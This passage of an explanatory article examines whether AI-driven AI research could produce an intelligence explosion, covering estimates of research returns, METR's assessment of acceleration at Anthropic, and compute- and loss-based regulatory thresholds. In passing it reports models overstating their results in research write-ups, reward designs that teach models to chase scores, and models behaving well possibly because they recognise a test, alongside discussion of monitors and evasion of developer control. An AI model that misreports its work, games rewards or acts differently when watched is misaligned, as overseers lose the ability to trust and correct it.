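| Second | 1.17 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Third | 1.66 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.125 |
| Fourth | 2.34 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| First ten together | 62 | 6.9 | 3.75 | 0.999 |

With *r* = 2, the doubling times are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. They never add up to more than 1, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time. With *r* = 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last, so growth slows even though AI is doing all the work.

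Nothing real becomes infinite, so when the formula gives infinity, something that the model leaves out must limit growth first, such as a cap on how efficient software can be or the months that a training run takes. If *r* is just above 1, growth also accelerates fairly gradually. With *r* = 1.2, the fourth doubling still takes two thirds as long as the first.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers have estimated *r* by comparing how fast a type of software improved with how much work people put into it. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated about 0.8 for chess programs, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve large logic puzzles, with wide margins of error. So *r* depends on the field, and language models are too new to have a long record.

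Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought made the best-known estimate of *r* for AI research in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), giving a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and a median of 1.2. At the bottom of that range each doubling takes one and a half times as long as the last, and at the top it takes a sixth as long, so the estimate favours an explosion but is far from establishing one. Based on simulations, they estimate about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

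Even the 20% outcome is slower than what Yudkowsky described in 2008. It would still leave governments and companies very little time to react.

### Experiments need chips

In the simple model, research consists only of thinking. AI researchers also have to test their ideas, which takes compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and only a minority of it went to the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest paid for experiments and other development work.

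Suppose research depends on labour and compute, *C*, through the Cobb-Douglas function *S*^*a* × *C*^(1−*a*). If the stock of chips stays fixed, *I* grows at the rate *I*^(*ar*), and an explosion needs *ar* above 1. If labour and compute matter equally, *a* is one half and *r* has to exceed 2. An *r* of 1.2 then gives an *ar* of 0.6, and growth slows. Historical estimates of *r* may also overstate labour's contribution, because experiment compute was usually growing alongside the number of researchers.

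A stricter version sets an absolute ceiling. In the formula

research = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*C*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

a negative *ρ* means that labour, *L*, is a poor substitute for compute. With chips fixed, even infinite labour then raises research only by a factor of 2^(−1/*ρ*). That is twofold at *ρ* = −1, almost sixfold at −0.4 and 32-fold at −0.2.

Nobody has measured *ρ* well. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it in 2025 from a decade of data on staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In their basic version, labour and compute were good substitutes. When they accounted for the need to scale up experiments along with the leading models, the two became complements, which would stall the loop. Davidson argued the same year that figures from ordinary industries overstate the problem, because better researchers can get more out of each chip by running smaller experiments,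 choosing them more carefully and stopping failing ones early.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

For a long time, the debate relied on competing theoretical models. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) added some data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR, which took no payment, sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees to Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen members of staff and studied the company's own figures on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

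METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. (AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year ago, which leaves out the condition about well-specified tasks.)

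The cause of the current acceleration in AI progress matters more to the feedback loop than its speed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

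Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI alone makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, since 80% of a 0.9-fold gain is about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model, the probability of so large an effect by November was below 4%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was less surprised, noting that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5-fold six weeks earlier.

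Outsiders can't check the most important step because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for crediting AI. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. METR is independent, has no financial stake and has seen the data, so its view is much more credible than a company's word, but the 80% figure is still a guess.

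### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, if the estimate is right, AI must be helping individual researchers by much more than a factor of two. She works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods. Suppose each used to supply half. If training runs keep growing at the old pace, methods must improve three times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double, since the average of one and three is two. Cotra puts the factor at two to three, to allow for uncertainty.

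Better methods come from research labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speedup. A company that moves faster also uses up its easy ideas faster, so it needs still more labour to keep the new pace. Cotra estimates that labour has to rise about tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

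The agreement between ten and twelve is weaker support than it looks. Cotra's figure depends on squaring an uncertain number, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Counts of code can also mislead. If coding was half of a researcher's job and the researcher now writes eight times as much code, the same kind of formula implies that total output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

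A controlled trial would be better evidence, and METR has piloted one. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't test the tenfold claim. But it suggests that newer models help engineers more than older ones, at least on a task with a clear score.

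### Three links in the chain

More capable models supply more research labour, which produces more research, which in turn produces more capable models. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks which parts of this loop the new evidence supports.

Davidson finds the first link much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful labour. On the second, progress has roughly doubled without a matching acceleration in compute, which challenges any economist who believed in a hard ceiling at about twofold. But a ceiling at sixfold or thirtyfold would not have shown up yet, and Davidson always considered those more plausible. The third link, which is closest to *r*, looks only a little stronger.

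He therefore considers early full automation of AI research much more likely than before, but an explosion afterwards only moderately more likely, and says it "could go either way". Even if *r* were well below 1, handing research over to AI would give a one-time speed-up without an explosion, which Davidson expects would make progress two or three times faster.

Cotra writes in a more alarming subtitle that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends on whether the acceleration does compound, and a company moving twice as fast as before could either speed up further or continue at the same pace.

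### The rival reading

nostalgebraist thinks the second is more likely. The company-by-company record has one doubling of pace at OpenAI, in 2024, and one at Anthropic, in late 2025. People put the first down to reinforcement learning and not to AI agents, which were then too weak to help much, so nostalgebraist asks why the second should have a different cause. The leading edge of the industry has not sped up twice, and is not moving four times as fast as before.

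This reading explains why the acceleration in METR's analysis fell from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold when METR included models from all developers. If OpenAI had already had the same boost during the baseline period, adding its models would lower the measured acceleration. METR offers two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

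Nostalgebraist's account has difficulties as well. Anthropic had been selling a model that reasons at length since February 2025, so the late arrival can only be reinforcement learning on a much larger scale, not reasoning itself. METR had Anthropic's figures for reinforcement learning and for training compute in each area, and still attributed most of the current pace to AI. Yet METR also says that other factors probably mattered more than AI in late 2025, which is when nostalgebraist dates the change. The two accounts disagree only about why progress was still fast in the autumn of 2026.

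The public data aren't enough to decide between them. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at the model Claude Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits well. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times normal for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. Two of the eleven Anthropic researchers quoted in the assessment named hiring as a main cause. Another favoured a non-AI cause, the name of which Anthropic redacted.

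The next year should help show which explanation is right. If the steeper slope is a late benefit from reinforcement learning, the line should stay straight at that slope, whereas a working feedback loop should keep bending it upward, including in the unreleased models that Anthropic shows to METR. For now, METR's interpretation seems somewhat more likely for the autumn of 2026, mostly because METR saw the internal data.

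### Whether models can invent a method

In the simple model, AI does all the research. But if people still have to do a tenth of the work at the old speed, research can never go more than ten times faster, however good the AI is at the other nine tenths. So how much the loop can speed up research depends on the tasks that AI does worst.

Epoch AI tested one of them in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did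 better but still didn't fully match the human method, even though they already knew of it.

This is one technique, and many human researchers given the same task would also have failed. But models had already settled open mathematical problems by then, so the low score is informative. A false claim of success is also harmful in a feedback loop, because the next round of research builds on it.

A July study by Kirgis and colleagues had a similar result on two unpublished research questions. Agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both sets of conclusions. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* says the agents lacked creativity and judgement, and warns that new bottlenecks may appear once these shortcomings are fixed.

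Agents do better when the goal is numerical. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had them train a 124-million-parameter GPT, about the size of GPT-1, to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. The agents started from a method that needs 3,290 steps, and the best result claimed on the public leaderboard is 2,600. The changes that help most are to the optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters. This is real AI research, of a kind that a program can do through many rounds of trial and error.

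OpenAI has measured the same unevenness internally. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. It published more detailed measurements in a second post in November. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They handle 79% of checks on training runs but fail three quarters of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

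*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these figures with forecasts from benchmarks. Extrapolating from the benchmarks suggested that the best models of September 2026 could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. That is 133 times Naam's central estimate of about 12 minutes, which is based on OpenAI's internal data. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because no model can reach 80% at any task length if one real task in five is impossible or badly specified. But real research contains such tasks, and a fully automated laboratory would have to recognise them.

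Another finding in OpenAI's data bears on the dispute about chips. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) notes that researchers' use of AI tokens had risen about tenfold since July and their code output perhaps eightfold, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion, because if AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, something similar should be visible at OpenAI, whose models are nearly as good.

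A shortage of compute would produce this pattern, because far more code would have to run on the same chips. The experiments may also have become better chosen, which counting them wouldn't show. And new models take months to train, so a productivity gain that began in July would barely have reached a released model by November. Still, these are the most detailed public figures on the second link, and they fit a bottleneck better than runaway growth.

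METR's newer tests of public models support the opposite conclusion. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also states that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, so the evidence may get worse just as it becomes most important.

### Pachocki's avalanche

Pachocki wrote that a burst of advances in pretraining like the one in mathematics "could conceivably" come as soon as 2027, overfeed.news reports. This would be an example of the same loop, applied to base models.

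Pretraining research resembles mathematics in that a model can use a single clear score, the loss, to test whether its idea worked, much as it can use a proof checker to test whether a proof is valid. But checking a proof takes little compute, while testing a pretraining idea properly means training a model, so a thousand new ideas would need a thousand experiments. Testing only on small models isn't enough, because an idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one.

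Two years of human research and unused chips, gw's explanation for the steep fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026, account for it well enough, so the fall doesn't show that the avalanche has begun. An avalanche might also happen only once. If AI finds ten years' worth of overlooked tricks in six months and then has to work as hard as people did for each new one, software improves a great deal but *r* stays below 1. Showing an explosion would require a second avalanche that took less time to arrive than the first.

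### What larger models add

None of the formulas for the loop includes a parameter count. A larger model is only one way to raise *S*; better training and running the model more efficiently also raise it.

Larger models can still speed up the loop. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines the jump in progress at Claude Mythos Preview, which, according to leaked information, is the first of a new tier of Anthropic models larger than the Opus models before it. The article notes that if extra compute caused the jump, it may be temporary, and progress may slow again as compute returns to its trend. In the meantime Anthropic has had a better research assistant, and METR and nostalgebraist disagree about whether that permanently raised the pace of progress.

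Some discoveries also require large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 on small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, out of an estimated 22,000-fold gain. Most of the additional gain they could explain came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage grows with compute. An automated laboratory restricted to small experiments could easily have overlooked the transformer. Davidson worries about this case, in which progress in methods slows whenever training runs stop growing.

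On the other hand, a model with five times as many active parameters needs about five times the compute per token, so the same chips can run only about a fifth as many copies of it. Training it also takes months, during which those chips can't run experiments. The larger model has to be a much better researcher to make up for this, and for routine engineering a smaller one may be the better choice.

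More chips speed up progress in every version of the model. If labour and compute matter equally and *r* is 1.2, the feedback loop fades when the stock of chips is fixed. But if the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, software quality eventually grows about sixfold a year, compared with roughly threefold in recent years. Progress would be fast and steady without accelerating out of control, and it would slow when growth in the supply of chips or electricity slowed.

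AI could eventually speed up the supply of compute as well. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops: one in software, one in chip design, and one in chip production by robots and automated factories. If all three were running, compute would no longer be fixed, and the condition for an explosion would be much easier to meet. But chip factories take years to build, so the production loop would start far more slowly than the software loop.

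## Model size and loss as danger lines

Most rules and proposals about dangerous AI set their threshold by some measure of a model's scale, even though a larger training run is only one way to speed up the feedback loop in AI research. OpenAI set an early threshold in 2019, when it held back the larger versions of GPT-2.

### GPT-2's staged release

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI said in the announcement that it was worried people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and produce spam and fake or abusive social media posts. Newspapers wrote that the company had built an AI too dangerous to release, which made it sound as if OpenAI was afraid of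 the model itself.

That kind of worry can be tested one model size at a time. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of GPT-2. The average was 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the full model, so the last doubling in size added little. OpenAI wrote in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then, two recent graduates of Brown University had trained and published their own copy, using about $50,000 of cloud computing.

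OpenAI had finished training the full model before it published the smallest one. Withholding the full model could delay misuse, but it would not have reduced any danger the model already posed inside the laboratory.

### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023, about a week after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk.

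Some of their reasons were ordinary, such as propaganda and lost jobs, and others were about superintelligence. They asked whether people should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and objected to a race towards "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". The last phrase is close to the third premise of the argument for fear, that growth brings abilities nobody foresees.

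The critics disagreed with one another as much as with the letter. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two others who had written a well-known 2021 paper with them on the risks of language models replied that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and neglected present harms, such as exploited workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little, and called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide end to large training runs. Sam Altman said that it lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause" and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time.

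Altman had a point about the nuance, because the letter did not define "more powerful". If it meant larger, the pause would have protected people for six months from a jump caused by size. OpenAI had not agreed to pause, but it went 23 months without releasing a model larger than GPT-4. In that time it released o1, its first reasoning model, which a ban on larger training runs would have allowed. If "more powerful" meant more capable, no laboratory could have known before training a model whether it would break the rule.

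### Compute thresholds in law

Governments that wanted a rule needed a number, and they chose training compute.

| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Duties above the line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order 14110 (October 2023) | 10²⁶ | tell the government about the training run and the results of safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model against theft | duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's power to fine in August 2026 |
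| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | publish a safety report with each new model and report serious incidents; the largest companies must also publish a safety plan | took effect in January 2026 |

The American order had a lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. In Europe, a model above 10²⁵ is presumed to pose "systemic risk". A company can contest that, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on a disclosure by Anthropic.

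Crossing the line brings scrutiny under these rules, but none of them forbids it. If greater size caused a sudden jump in ability, the rules could at most ensure that someone was watching. They do address more than misuse. The preamble to the EU Act mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. The California law covers models that evade their developer's control, and it requires the largest companies to assess the risks of using their models internally, which is where a runaway process would begin.

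Compute is attractive as a threshold mainly because a company knows it in advance. The company must plan a training run's budget, chips and schedule before it starts, but can measure loss and test scores only once it has a model. The American order also covered any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days, so the government could have known which sites were capable of such a run. Compute is also expensive, so a compute threshold spares universities and small firms. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, defends the approach only as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine more closely, not as a way to decide which safeguards a model needs.

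### What a compute line misses

Even as a filter it sorts models oddly. These are Epoch AI's estimates, some of them speculative:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | yes | no |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 | yes | yes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | yes | no |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 150 | narrowly not | no |
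| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 166 | yes | yes |

The three models in the middle have nearly the same ability, and they fall above both lines, between them and below both.

A fixed compute threshold also permits more capable models every year as training becomes more efficient. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023 would need less than 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the European threshold. Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because it raises ability a great deal with little compute, although California counts that compute towards the total. Neither law counts the computation a model uses when it reasons at length for a customer. Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), called the thresholds shortsighted for reasons like these. The same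 year, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, warning that focusing on the largest models could give "a false sense of security".

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than the legal line of 10²⁶ FLOP to train, often far less, and that some of these had advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that a company might stay at the frontier indefinitely without a training run above that line, even with no limit on the speed of its research, 机器之心 reports. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments and synthetic data use so much of it. Anthropic has been asking since June for the legal line to be lowered to 10²⁵ FLOP.

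The disclosure worried people who want an international agreement. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that many proposed treaties depend on monitoring large clusters of chips, and that one of them, Plan A, would let everyone publish better training methods because only monitored clusters could use them. If frontier models need so little compute, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train them. Nesov replied that the disclosure covered only "most" Claude models, so the largest may be exceptions, and guessed that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By that guess, training a similar model with methods three times as efficient would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP. A compute line can therefore work for a time, but somebody has to keep lowering it as training methods improve.

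### Pachocki's common limits

A limit on loss would not need to be lowered to account for more efficient training methods. If a company finds a method that is three times as efficient, it can reach a lower loss with the same compute, so it hits the limit sooner. This holds whether people or AI systems found the method. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Tenobrus, the METR employee, prefers loss to compute as a basis for pacing for this reason.

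In his November 2026 post Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, and would then agree on the next. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He also expects current auditing methods to get worse as loss approaches 0.70, partly because models will more often recognise that they are being tested. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the full passage.

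According to 机器之心, he chose loss because it puts general ability into one number, doesn't top out as benchmarks do, may give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test, and can be measured before the reinforcement learning stage begins. Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. A week later, he and Brockman asked laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Their stated fear was superintelligence, which had not been the stated fear in 2019.

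Of the lines so far, this one best fits the fear that increasing a model's size will cause a sudden jump in ability. If abilities appear without warning as loss falls, the careful approach is to lower loss in small steps and pause to examine the model after each one. But nobody knows where the steps should be, and Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is only an extrapolation.

The companies would also have to agree on how to measure loss. Anthropic's published losses run from 0.313 for its first Claude model in 2023 to 0.225 for an unreleased one in November 2026. On OpenAI's scale, even 0.313 would be far past the proposed danger zone. The two companies test on different text, and Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's tokenizer cuts words into more pieces, which lowers the loss on each piece. OpenAI employees answered that adjusting for this is easy, and it probably is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover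 (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could quite easily build one test set for everyone.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan praised OpenAI for publishing its record and considers loss an excellent research tool. As a limit, he thinks it has three drawbacks.

A danger line based on loss misses whatever reinforcement learning adds, as the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 showed. In the figures that 机器之心 gives, GPT-4.5 has a loss of 0.876 and scores 137 on Anthropic's index, AECI, while o3 has a loss of 0.902 and scores 149. A rule blocking models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3. Three of Anthropic's own models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, all have a loss of 0.279 but score 130, 133 and 140.5. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the index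 scores come from differing test set-ups, but those differences are unlikely to explain gaps this wide.

The second drawback is that a company could raise its model's loss without making the model less capable. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its loss becomes infinite the first time a Z turns up in the test text, yet it could be as capable as any other model. An auditor would notice that. Kaplan's examples are subtler: changing how the learning rate shrinks at the end of training, adding a second training objective, or letting the format of the test text differ from what the model has seen. None of these need hurt the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. To score worse on a broad index of ability, by contrast, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie. Davidmanheim still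 thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives, as long as nobody sabotages it on purpose.

Kaplan's third objection is that a cap might make models less safe. A company that can't improve its base model will apply more reinforcement learning to a smaller one. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in just one of them can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan offers some evidence from four models that went through later training at about the same time. In automated audits, where a lower score means less misbehaviour, Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, which has the strongest base model, scored 2.67.

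This support is weak, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognising a test, so it may have behaved well only because it was being tested. On the other side, OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less written reasoning to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitors to improve along with the models. Neither company has shown which effect is larger.

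### How much a cap would slow progress

Ivanov put a number on the first of these objections. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and measured the loss of each one's base model on text newer than anything the models had trained on. He corrected for differences between tokenizers and fitted a straight-line formula:

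ECI = *a* + *b* × loss + *c* × release date

The coefficient *c*, the yearly gain among models whose base models predict text equally well, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The frontier of open-weight reasoning models rose by 13.3 points a year over the period. The first figure is 52% of the second, with an interval of 35% to 75%. If that share were the same for the leading closed models, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

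Ivanov states his conclusion conditionally. His sample has only nineteen models and excludes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did not fit on his machine. The companies in the sample were also free to improve their base models. Under a cap, they would put that effort into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning instead, and progress at fixed loss would probably speed up.

OpenAI's record suggests that a cap might do even less than he estimates. Its ECI scores kept climbing through 2025 while its base models hardly improved, much as if a cap had been in force. But the company was then spending heavily on reinforcement learning for the first time, and it can't repeat that jump from almost nothing. So a cap in 2027 might slow it more than the same cap would have in 2025.

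Half speed would still have some value, but a cap on loss could also cause the jump it is meant to prevent. As Lorica notes in his summary of Anthropic's objections, laboratories would keep discovering better methods during the cap. They could then use them all at once when it ended. If the cap lasted two years, while methods became three times as efficient and the stock of chips grew 3.3-fold each year, the first training run afterwards would have about a hundred times the effective compute of the last one before the cap. That increase approaches the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and developers would have no intermediate models in which to spot warning signs.

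Larsen and colleagues call this store of unused progress an overhang, and add that somebody could leak or steal it. They still support a cap, because it would provide valuable time and the companies could lift it gradually, but they would prefer one that also limited research on training methods. They are less hopeful about the runaway process, because they find it plausible that later training alone could turn one of today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build still smarter systems despite the cap.

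### Measuring the research instead

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks any limit on the models a company may train is the wrong kind of limit, since the research continues regardless. He would rather cap compute or make companies wait before they deploy a new model.

Kaplan's alternative would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model's ability, whether it can evade monitoring, how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how far people remain involved in that research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures and test unreleased models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and what they use their compute for. None of these three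 measures depends on the size of a model. They are meant to track the runaway process, and would probably give little warning of a leap from one large training run.

Measurements alone can't stop an explosion. Kaplan also supports a waiting period, proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait some days before using it in research on more capable AI. An explosion requires each doubling to take less time than the last, and the wait would limit how quickly one generation could follow another. If each had to wait at least 60 days, for example, there could be no more than about six generations a year, however capable the models became. A company could get around the rule by making each generation a bigger step, or by updating a model continually and never calling it new, so the rule would need a definition of a new model that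 doesn't depend on its size.
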